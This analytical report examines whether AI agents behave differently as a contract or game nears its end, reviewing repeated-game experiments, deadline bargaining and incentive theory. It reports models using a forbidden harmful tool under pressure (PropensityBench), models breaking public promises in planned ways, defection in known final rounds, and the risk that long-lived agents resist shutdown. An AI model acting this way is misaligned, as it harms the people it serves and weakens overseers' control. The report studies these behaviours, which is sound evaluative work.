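Fabio Pardo and colleagues set out two ways to handle time limits in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the training method should add to the final reward a terminal value, which estimates what the agent would have earned had the episode continued. A client that wants to know whether training could make the end date affect the agent's decisions should ask the vendor how long the training episodes were and how the score treated costs still outstanding when an episode ended.

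### Final rounds in human writing

Language models first learn by predicting human writing, which includes many descriptions of how people act when an arrangement is about to end. Textbooks contain proofs that rational players defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and employees working out their notice swap advice on how little work they can get away with. A model that reads "this is the final round" could imitate this behaviour without calculating whether it would benefit and without having an objective that stops at *T*.

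Imitation could also make an agent behave better near the end date, because people also write generous farewells and careful handover notes. The prediction is only that mentioning an ending will change behaviour. The direction of the change may depend on whether the prompt reads like a game theory exercise or a letter to a colleague.

Experiments could show whether a model defects in the last round because it calculates or because it imitates familiar stories. "Round 10 of 10" and "the final round" give the same information, so a calculating agent should treat them alike, but an imitating one may not. A calculating agent should also respond to a terminal value, such as a penalty for damage that follows the last round. If a model defects despite that penalty, a finite objective is a poor explanation.

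### Knowing the date

All of these routes except a year-round training habit require the agent to know that the end is near, so it needs both today's date and the end date. Vendors often put today's date in the agent's instructions, and order records and emails carry timestamps. The end date may be in a contract file or in a supplier's message asking who will handle orders in February. A counter such as "day 358 of 365" supplies both.

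The retailer could try to withhold the end date, so that the agent faced something closer to a random ending. But the agent needs the date to wind down its work sensibly. It may also find out the date anyway, and the retailer might not notice.

### Memory and identity across tasks

Some newer agents keep an account, a memory and a record of past work for months, so their treatment today can depend on what they did last week. Su proposes to use this persistence as an incentive, by giving agents that do good work a larger computing budget or wider permissions and taking these away from agents that do bad work. Su claims that a system whose choices take account of its record and memory can behave as if it valued the future, not that the software wants these things.

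The theory treats persistence as a discount factor, δ, the weight the agent gives to the next period. Deleting the agent's memory and record sets δ to zero. In each period the agent chooses high or low effort, which succeeds with probability *p*_H or *p*_L and costs *c*_H or *c*_L. The client pays a bonus *w* for each verified success, and *s* measures how reliable the verification is. The expected gains per period are

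u_H = wsp_H − c_H and u_L = wsp_L − c_L.

If the client verifies a failure, it stops paying bonuses for good. Su's proof compares u_H/(1 − δ), the value of high effort in every period, with u_L, the value of one period of low effort and nothing afterwards. High effort is worthwhile when

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

This comparison assumes that low effort always ends the relationship and high effort never does. In the theorem's contract, however, a verified failure ends the relationship, and work can succeed or fail at either level of effort.

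The difference can be large. Suppose the bonus is $10 and the client checks every result. Careful work costs $5 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while careless work costs $1 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The expected gains are $4 and $5, so Su's formula requires a δ of at least 0.2. If a failure ends the relationship and a success continues it, careful work in every period is worth $4/(1 − 0.9δ). One careless period followed by careful work is worth $5 plus 0.6δ times that amount. Careful work is therefore better only when δ is at least 1/2.1, or about 0.48. If careful work cost $3.50 and succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the formula would give 0.3, but no value of δ below 1 would be enough.

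The theorem also assumes that δ is the same in every period, so it does not cover a contract with a known end. If the retailer will delete the agent's memory and record on 31 January, δ is zero for the last complaint, however long the agent has served, and backward induction can start from that complaint.

Su's evidence on persistence comes from a simulator whose agents are programmed to respond to incentives. Even there, removing the benefit of continued service lowered the return on computing costs by only 0.1 per cent. Su explains that the simulated bonus was already large enough to make high effort worthwhile without the prospect of continued service. In another test, continued service raised effort by 2.2 per cent when verification was weak and by 4.8 per cent when it was stronger, although under the theory the effect should be larger when verification is weak. Su reports this as a boundary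 case, not as support for the theorem.

In the simulator, effort fades under fixed contracts, with a half-life of 41.5 tasks for an agent that has only a standing prompt. But that agent's settings include a decay constant of 60 tasks, which implies a half-life of 60 × ln 2, or 41.6 tasks. The fading appears to be an input to the simulation, so it cannot count as evidence that real agents lose effort over time.

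Su also ran an experiment with two real language models. Each of 60 short tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, ran under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. Half of the runs included a message with the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". With the smaller model, the success rate was 90 per cent under neutral wording and 86.7 per cent with the message, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.62). In the set-up that sent the higher-value tasks to the larger model, every run succeeded under both wordings.

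The result is weak evidence that incentive wording has no effect. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the wording could hardly change the results, which left only 15 scheduling tasks to show a difference. The experiment also does not closely test the effect of an end date, because the message threatened the model's "continued employment" without giving a date, and the runs included no later work for the model to gain or lose.

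The amount of computing did change the results. The larger model, a longer thinking budget and a second attempt after a failure raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the overall cost. A vendor could cut computing in the last month of a contract to save money. The retailer would then see worse work as the end date approached, even though the date had not affected the AI agent's own decisions.

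Su acknowledges that longer-lived agents bring a further risk. If continued operation serves an agent's objective, so does preventing the client from switching it off. An agent without a stake in the future has less reason to resist shutdown, although it also has less reason to behave well near its end date.

### Rival causes: clocks, deadlines and drift

An agent may also change its behaviour near the end date because it misjudges time. A language model has no clock of its own and infers the time from timestamps, message dates and its record of what it has done. Coding agents tend to overestimate how long a job will take them, especially a short one, and they judge elapsed time much better when they can see timestamps or a clock. The retailer's agent might therefore stop investigating difficult complaints on 20 January because it wrongly expects each one to take two weeks. This would still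 be an end-of-contract effect, since the approaching end date would have caused it, but the remedy would be a clock and better estimates. Misjudging time could matter even more in timed negotiations. It could also hide an end-of-contract effect, since an agent that has lost track of the date cannot respond to the approaching deadline.

Pressure to finish a task is a more serious rival explanation. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models nearly 6,000 simulated tasks in areas such as cybersecurity. Each task came with a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The instructions stated that both would do the job but that the forbidden one would cause harm. The permitted tool always returned an error. If a model did not then use the forbidden tool, it received up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last. On average, the models used the forbidden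 tool in 18.6 per cent of tasks before any pressure and in 46.9 per cent by the end of the messages. When asked directly, they identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99 per cent of cases.

These figures are averages across six kinds of pressure: time, financial losses, shrinking resources, the threat of replacement, the offer of more power and the absence of oversight. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* nevertheless presented them as evidence that agents cheat to meet deadlines. The article also describes a model whose misuse rose from just over 2 per cent to above 40 per cent under pressure. Only OpenAI's o3 started that low, and pressure alone raised its rate to 10.5 per cent. The rate reached 40.3 per cent only when the forbidden tool also had a harmless-sounding name.

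Even the messages about time changed several things at once. The deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away, while the stated damage from delay grew and the senders became more senior. The models also had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 156 by the end, which gave them many more failed attempts and more chances to misuse the forbidden tool. Pressure itself probably contributed, because some models made over 90 per cent of their forbidden calls directly after a pressure message. The averages do not show how much of the pressure's effect was due to a near deadline.

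A task deadline can fall in any month, and the contract usually continues after it. Such a deadline is easy to confuse with the contract's end date in January, when the retailer may want every open complaint closed before the handover. It would be fairer to compare urgent complaints in the last week with urgent complaints in June than with an ordinary day in June.

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour over a long run. An agent that works for months builds up messages, notes and summaries of summaries. Its original instructions become a smaller part of what it reads, and an error in its notes can affect many later decisions.

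Drift depends on how long the agent has been running, whereas an end-of-contract effect depends on how long it has left. Data from a single twelve-month contract cannot separate the two, because day 350 is always 15 days before the end. A better test would compare two identical agents that start together, one on a six-month contract and one on a twelve-month contract. In the sixth month, drift should affect both, but only the agent on the shorter contract is near its end date. The retailer could also restart its agent on 20 January with a clean memory, the same instructions and the same end date. If the unusual refusals stopped, the more likely cause would be something the agent had accumulated over the year.

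## What language models do in the last round of repeated games

To test whether a language model defects because a game is about to end, an experimenter must tell the model which round is last. A good test also includes the same game without a known last round, to show whether the model would have defected anyway.

### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Its analysis of final rounds covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from ten of these games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One version has the same payoffs as the monthly orders between the retailer and its supplier. Each prompt labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, listed all earlier moves, and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The table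 shows how often eight of the models cooperated.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
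| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated fully in round one, 55.6 per cent of the time in round nine and 56.9 per cent in round ten, so the last round made no visible difference. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, never cooperated more than 2.7 per cent of the time, so its rate could hardly fall in the last round.

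Some models fit none of these patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation nearly in half in the last round, so the paper's headline claim, that Anthropic's leading models sustain 57 per cent cooperation to the end, is true of only three of the four. GPT-4.1 behaved much like Gemini 3 Pro.

According to a methods note in the paper, the leading models had samples of as few as seven sequences each. This appears to be a mistake, because the counts in the table match the percentages (54.1 per cent is 33 of 61) and add up to exactly 7,668 across all 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro therefore went from 33 cooperative choices in round nine to none in round ten, a drop far too large to be chance.

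The figure for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because it depends on the opponents. Affonso tested the nine leading models only against scripted players, and at least three of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma open with a defection, including one that defects in every round. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. If those rates held in round ten, the model would cooperate 56.9 per cent of the time when about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Its cooperation may therefore have declined over the ten rounds only because it was retaliating.

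Retaliation can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro defected in round ten, since some of the scripted opponents never defect first. Affonso compares its play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. A simpler explanation is that the model identified a higher payoff from waiting until round ten to defect, which doesn't require a theory of what the opponent believes.

Affonso puts final-round cooperation among people at 10 to 20 per cent. The rate was 3 or 4 per cent among experienced players in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, so Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 look more like experienced human players than the Claude models do.

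The averages also combine games with different incentives. In one, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units between them. Taking less can be in a player's own interest there, even in the last round, so backward induction does not predict zero cooperation in every game. The leading models also faced each script only once per game, and no version had an unknown ending.

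### The same game with a different ending

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma games with and without a known last round. They paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with one another and with copies of themselves, for a total of 15 pairings. Each pair played ten rounds under both conditions, once with a prompt that gave the length as at least ten rounds and once with a prompt that gave it as exactly ten.

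With "at least ten" rounds, every model cooperated in every round. With "exactly ten", four of the five models still did. Only GPT-5 defected, always in round ten.

This comes close to a test of how an end date affects behaviour, and GPT-5's change is hard to attribute to anything but the ending. However, the sample is small because GPT-5 took part in only five of the 15 pairings, and the researchers chose settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. GPT-5 also did not apply the same reasoning to round nine, but it had little reason to, since four of its five opponents were still cooperating in round ten.

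Pal and colleagues also tried random endings, with a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance that the game would stop after each round. For these, they asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, rather than having it play whole games.

As the ending became more likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round, and GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after a round in which it had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers whatever the probability of ending. It punished a defection for one round and then returned to cooperating. An opponent can exploit this by defecting twice, which earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, when both players defect. Cooperating in both rounds would also earn 6 points, 3 in each, but defecting earns more in the first round, which is an advantage whenever the game might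 end before the second.

Llama 3.3 70B switched to a less forgiving strategy, permanent punishment, when the prompt mentioned a chance that the game would end. It used this strategy whether the chance was 1 or 50 per cent. Permanent punishment can sustain cooperation at all of these probabilities, so the choice was not an error, but Llama seems to have responded to the kind of ending rather than to its probability.

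In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found something similar in smaller models. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributed one lost 0.6 on balance, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

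The instruction-tuned version of the largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. The smaller models contributed about the same in both cases. But when Teo explicitly pointed out the final round, even the largest model still contributed its usual amount, apart from one result that did not recur. People in the same game start by contributing about half their tokens and give 0.91 fewer each round, whereas the Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

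When Teo told the large model that the other players contributed more on average, it raised its own contribution about as steeply as people do. Teo concludes that the model recalls a level of cooperation that suits the type of game, rather than reasoning backward from the last round.

Teo attributes the contrast with Affonso's results to model size, arguing that larger models can reason about the ending and smaller ones can't. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all cooperated in a known last round. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and the other three were leading commercial models when they came out.

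### Declines with other causes

An experiment that hides the number of rounds can't test backward induction. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected an earlier version of their paper on this point. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number. The earlier version nonetheless compared the models' cooperation with constant defection, the prediction for players who know which round is last.

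A model that expects the game to continue after round 15 has a good reason to cooperate in that round, so its cooperation doesn't indicate poor reasoning. If it had defected, the ending could have been the cause only if the model had guessed how many rounds there would be.

The correction also removed much of an apparent late decline in cooperation. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76 per cent, but much of the fall came from Kimi K2, a reasoning model made by Moonshot. It often used up its 1,024-token allowance before answering, and the software recorded every empty reply as a defection. Empty replies made up 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. Among valid replies, cooperation was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15.

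Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) told their models how many rounds they would play, and report in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds. Three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds in which each player either contributed 10 points or kept them. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared the result equally. Even at 2.9, a contribution of 10 returned only 9.67 to the player who made it, so a player always earned more by keeping the points.

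However, cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and was already falling in the first three rounds, more steeply when the game was in Vietnamese than in English. Such an early decline is weak evidence that the models were reacting to the game ending in round ten, because a player who sees others keep their points has a reason to stop contributing in any round.

The prompts also gave the players cooperative or selfish personalities, and the selfish players contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time. Each curve averages only six to ten runs, and Huynh and colleagues did not test a version with an unknown ending. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, which also lasted ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead drifted towards cooperation.

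### One added sentence

Prompt wording can change a model's strategy more than a known ending does. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt for a game of "several rounds". Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had previously cooperated with any opponent that cooperated with them, then defected almost always, even in the first round. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated until its opponent defected, and GPT-5 still tended to repeat moves that had scored well, which keeps mutual cooperation going.

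The added sentence did not change the payoffs, since the original prompt had already told the models that their reward was the total points they collected. Constant defection is also a poor way to collect points from an opponent that punishes it. The three models seem to have taken the sentence as a cue to compete rather than to calculate which strategy would score best. When the added sentence instead asked the models to maximise their points but keep the other player's welfare in mind, all five cooperated and readily forgave defections.

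An instruction to maximise points and a known last round led different models to defect. GPT-5 defected in the known last round but kept cooperating when the prompt asked it to maximise its points. The three models that switched to constant defection under that instruction had cooperated in the known last round. Pal and colleagues tested the instruction in a game with no known last round, so the result doesn't show how the two would combine. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' coin games combined a similar instruction with a known length, and the reasoning models responded to the length.

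Rewording the prompt can change a model's behaviour this much too. In another game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied, players draw a number from one to six and can gain by overstating it, unless the opponent challenges them. When GPT-4o-mini held a low number, it bluffed 8 per cent of the time under the original prompt and 65 to 67 per cent under two plainer descriptions of the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 per cent of the time under all three. The plainer prompts also displayed the permitted claims more prominently, which may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's change.

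### Different versions, different endings

Last-round behaviour can change a lot between versions of a model. In Affonso's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2 per cent of last rounds and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated in 58.9 per cent, against the same kinds of opponents. A vendor that made this upgrade in the middle of a contract would have unintentionally changed how its agent behaves at the end of it.

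Overall cooperation rose with some newer models and fell with others. Among Google's cheaper Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent with 2.5 and 56.8 per cent with 3. It fell from 56.2 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o to 38.5 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent with GPT-5. Among OpenAI's larger models, it rose from 23.0 per cent with GPT-5.3 to 48.4 per cent with GPT-5.4.

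Affonso makes OpenAI's decline sound worse than it was. The paper's 33-fold fall compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Affonso also warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but in the paper's own figures defection slightly less than doubles, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent.

Differences in opponents also distort comparisons between large and small models. Anthropic's four leading models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its cheaper Haiku models about 40 per cent, and Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with capability. But the Haiku models also played against other language models, including habitual defectors. If Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did, its cooperation rate after round one would have been about 51 per cent instead of 37. The rate for Opus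 4.6 was 68 per cent, so opponents could account for nearly half the gap, although a model's own defections also prompt its opponents to defect.

Differences between model versions help to explain why Pal and colleagues found so little defection in the last round. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro models they tested cooperated to the end, whereas the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro models that Affonso tested almost never did. The difference in opponents can't explain this, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated about half the time against the same scripts in round nine. The trend is less clear with the Claude models. Sonnet 4 cooperated to the end, Sonnet 4.5 often did not, and Sonnet 4.6 did so more often than Sonnet 4.5.

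The answer format may also have contributed. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt asked for a single letter and no explanation, whereas Affonso's models wrote out some reasoning in each round. If the ten-round games used the same basic format, GPT-4o could not reason through the last round before answering. The format does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated, since it reasons before it answers.

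### A disposition or a failure to calculate?

Pal and colleagues point out that defection is the best choice in the last round whatever a player believes about the opponent. A player needs no backward induction to work this out, so cooperation in that round is not a failure of backward induction.

A general lack of ability is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round. Affonso's tests include games that reward several steps of reasoning about other players, and the 25 models' scores on those games varied far less than their cooperation did, with no systematic difference between developers. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, because their written reasoning still refers to fairness and mutual benefit in round ten. Affonso also acknowledges that the models may not be inclined to apply multi-step reasoning to cooperation, even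 if they are capable of it.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by asking the model which choice earns more points in a single final round, and then having it play that round. A model that answers correctly and still cooperates has not miscalculated. Varying the payoffs would also help. A model that values fairness should still defect if the gain is large enough, whereas one that has overlooked the ending should react to the size of the gain no differently in the final round than in earlier ones.

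A model that cooperates in one game may also fail to cooperate in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five copies of a model play six different games for ten rounds each. In each round, the players wrote a private plan, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one player had to bear a cost for the group. Across the games, the rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

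Most of these broken promises were planned. In the games with the most promise-breaking, the models' private plans already described the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. Some broken promises did no harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if everyone had ordered selfishly.

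Shi and colleagues describe several ways in which promise-breaking changed over the ten rounds, none of them a jump at the end. In the restaurant game, Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, 6 per cent in the second and 12 to 28 per cent after that. In the game where one player pays for the group, GPT-5.2 broke more promises over time, but the rise came in the first half. The lack of a jump at the end would be evidence about known endings only if the models knew how many rounds they would play.

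A habit of returning cooperation in certain games fits the results better than a general commitment to fair dealing does. The habit is strong in Opus 4.6, and a known last round does not seem to weaken it. But cooperation depends heavily on the type of game, and the one-sentence experiment shows that it can depend as much on the instructions, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.

### From the game to the shop

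Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma does not even predict behaviour in other textbook games. In Affonso's bargaining games, where two players claim shares of a fixed sum, models that cooperated 70 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma claimed no less than the others. A cooperative score is therefore weak evidence of how the retailer's agent will treat a supplier in January.

The retailer's agent would also work under long instructions about refunds, discounts and tone. Affonso used no such background instructions, and planned to use cover stories and assigned goals but did not test them at scale. The sentence that Pal and colleagues added resembles instructions a shop might well write, such as "maximise profit". Its effect suggests that a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt is a poor guide to its behaviour under a commercial one.

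The games make defection unusually easy for both the players and the experimenter to recognise. Both sides have the same two options, everyone can see the payoffs, and each move is revealed before the next round. But when the retailer's agent refuses a valid refund, the customer may leave without complaining, and neither the agent nor the shop learns what the refusal cost. The customer also has no equivalent move in return. The last round is also less clearly marked in a contract than in a game that labels it "round 10 of 10".

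These differences could make agents behave better or worse in real work than in the games. A numbered final round and a table of points are more likely than a customer's complaint about a broken kettle to make a model recall textbook strategy. But a shop can give its agent a sales target and deadline, which neutral games don't include.

Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro when a game would end was enough to change their choices, even though nobody had asked them to exploit the ending. A client therefore can't assume that its agent will behave the same way on the last day of a contract just because its instructions give it no reason to act differently.

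Results for particular models go out of date quickly. The newest models in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were all available by April 2026, and a service that a retailer buys later may run on a successor. Last-round play can change a lot from one release to the next, as it did between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The vendor would need to repeat an end-date test for every new version, using the agent's real instructions and realistic cases.

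## Negotiating as a deadline approaches

The retailer's agent also bargains with suppliers. If two negotiating parties run out of time, both lose the deal, whereas the last round of a prisoner's dilemma arrives whatever the players do.

### Splitting a surplus of 100

Suppose a supplier will sell a batch of kettles for $500 or more, and a retailer will pay up to $600. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $100 gap is the surplus they are negotiating over. If they haven't agreed by five o'clock on Friday, the supplier sells the batch elsewhere for $500 and neither gains anything from the talks.

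If the supplier can make an offer so late that the retailer has time only to accept or reject it, the supplier can ask for $599. A retailer that cares only about money accepts, because gaining $1 is better than gaining nothing, and the supplier gets $99 of the surplus. If the retailer makes the last offer, it can offer $501 and get the $99 itself.

The last offer also affects the ones before it. Suppose the supplier will make the last offer on Friday, and waiting from Thursday to Friday would reduce the surplus by $20 because of missed sales. If the supplier refuses Thursday's offer, it can expect almost $80 on Friday. The retailer therefore has to offer a price of about $580 on Thursday, which gives the supplier about $80 of the surplus and leaves the retailer about $20. If waiting didn't reduce the surplus, the retailer would keep almost nothing on either day.

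Refusing a decent offer becomes riskier as the deadline nears. Suppose an offer would give the retailer $40 of the surplus, and one more exchange of messages would raise that to $50. Refusing makes sense only if the chance of finishing the exchange in time is above 40/50, or 80 per cent. Finishing in time may be nearly certain on Monday, but it may not be with ten minutes left. A negotiator needs to know how much time remains to judge that chance.

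### Why people settle late

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported in 1988 that bargainers in experiments reached many of their agreements just before time ran out. This clustering persisted under different bargaining terms, even though other results varied.

In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) tested whether people wait on purpose. A proposer and a responder had 25 tokens to divide. The proposer could keep making offers, each higher than the last, until the responder accepted or the proposer gave up. With no deadline, a responder who cares only about money should hold out for 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the last second and offer one token.

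The deadline changed behaviour in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. With a one-minute limit, 87.5 per cent of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Responders who reached an agreement received 10.5 tokens on average, compared with 13.3 without a deadline.

The one-minute games also failed more often, with about 22 per cent ending without agreement, compared with 13 per cent of the games with no limit. If failed games count as zero, the deadline raised the proposer's average by about 1.1 tokens, from 10.2 to 11.3, and cut the responder's by about 3.5, from 11.7 to 8.2.

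Giving bargainers less time does not reliably make them concede more. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, opening proposals and concessions were very similar at different levels of time pressure, but bargainers under more pressure more often failed to agree.

### When the relationship ends too

Suppose an AI agent buying kettles for a shop has to agree on terms with a supplier by Friday. The deadline gives both sides a reason to settle, but it doesn't make lying any safer, because the supplier may sell to the shop again in March. The end of the whole relationship wouldn't give either side a reason to settle sooner, but it would remove the later penalty for a bluff or a broken promise.

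Suppose the retailer's agent could save $40 by inventing a cheaper quote from a rival supplier. The current supplier has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, and would then charge $20 more on every later order, so the expected penalty is $10 per later order. On average, the bluff loses $60 if ten orders remain after this one and gains $30 if only one does.

The retailer will go on buying kettles after 31 January, so the bluff is bad for it even in the last week of the AI contract. An agent told to minimise costs by 31 January would ignore the later orders and count the bluff as a gain.

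### A clock the agent cannot see

Older negotiating programs took the deadline as an input. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Peyman Faratin and colleagues introduced formulas in 1998 that calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. A language model usually has to estimate how much time has passed, and does so badly without a clock.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, measured how real-time deadlines affect bargaining. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiating seven issues, including salary, holidays and location. Each had a private table of points for the possible terms and an alternative worth 4,500 points if the talks failed. Some terms mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading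 concessions.

The negotiators had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software deducted the time a model took to respond, plus the time it would take to speak each message at 150 words a minute, and the models were told this rule. In one condition, the prompt stated the time limit once, at the start. In the other, each incoming message also showed the seconds left.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version that then ran ChatGPT, closed 12 of 300 deals (4 per cent) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32 per cent) with it. With a limit of 360 seconds, the countdown raised the rate from 11 to 56 per cent. The offers hardly changed in total value, but for an offer worth the same to the recipient, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by about six.

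In most of the failed negotiations, the two sides passed up a good deal. The last offers were worth about 19,500 points to them combined, more than double the 9,000 they would get from their alternatives.

When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, the same model closed about 99 per cent of deals, and five messages in total were enough. In the timed talks with no countdown, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough messages to reach a deal but didn't. Sehgal and colleagues caution that a turn limit also removes the need to keep messages short, which makes the comparison imperfect.

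### Reminders and urgency

A countdown shows how much time is left, but it also keeps drawing attention to the deadline. To separate these effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number of seconds with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed even more deals with the reminder than with the countdown. The reminder appeared from the second message onward, however much time was left, so an agent could follow it without tracking time.

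In May 2026 they tried two more kinds of help. One repeated the total time limit at every turn. The other told the model to estimate the elapsed time before replying, based on the number of words exchanged. The table shows the percentage of deals closed, with new baselines for each test.

| Model | Help added | Limit stated once | With the help | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
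| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Limit repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Own estimate | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Estimating the time worked better than a countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but slightly worse than doing neither for GPT-5 mini. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

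A client can also tell its agent how to treat a deadline. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user had told a selling agent to become more pragmatic as the deadline neared. When the buyer repeated an offer of $41 and called it a closing offer, the agent asked the user whether to accept or to try for a dollar or two more. The paper lists the exchange among its examples of misaligned behaviour. Many clients would welcome the question in a negotiation that lasts days, but if there are only minutes left, the deal could fall through while the agent waits for an answer.

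### Differences between models

Sehgal and colleagues ran the main comparison on ten model configurations. The last column below gives the average number of messages when the prompt stated the limit only once.

| Model | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, countdown | Messages per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
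| GPT-5 mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 |

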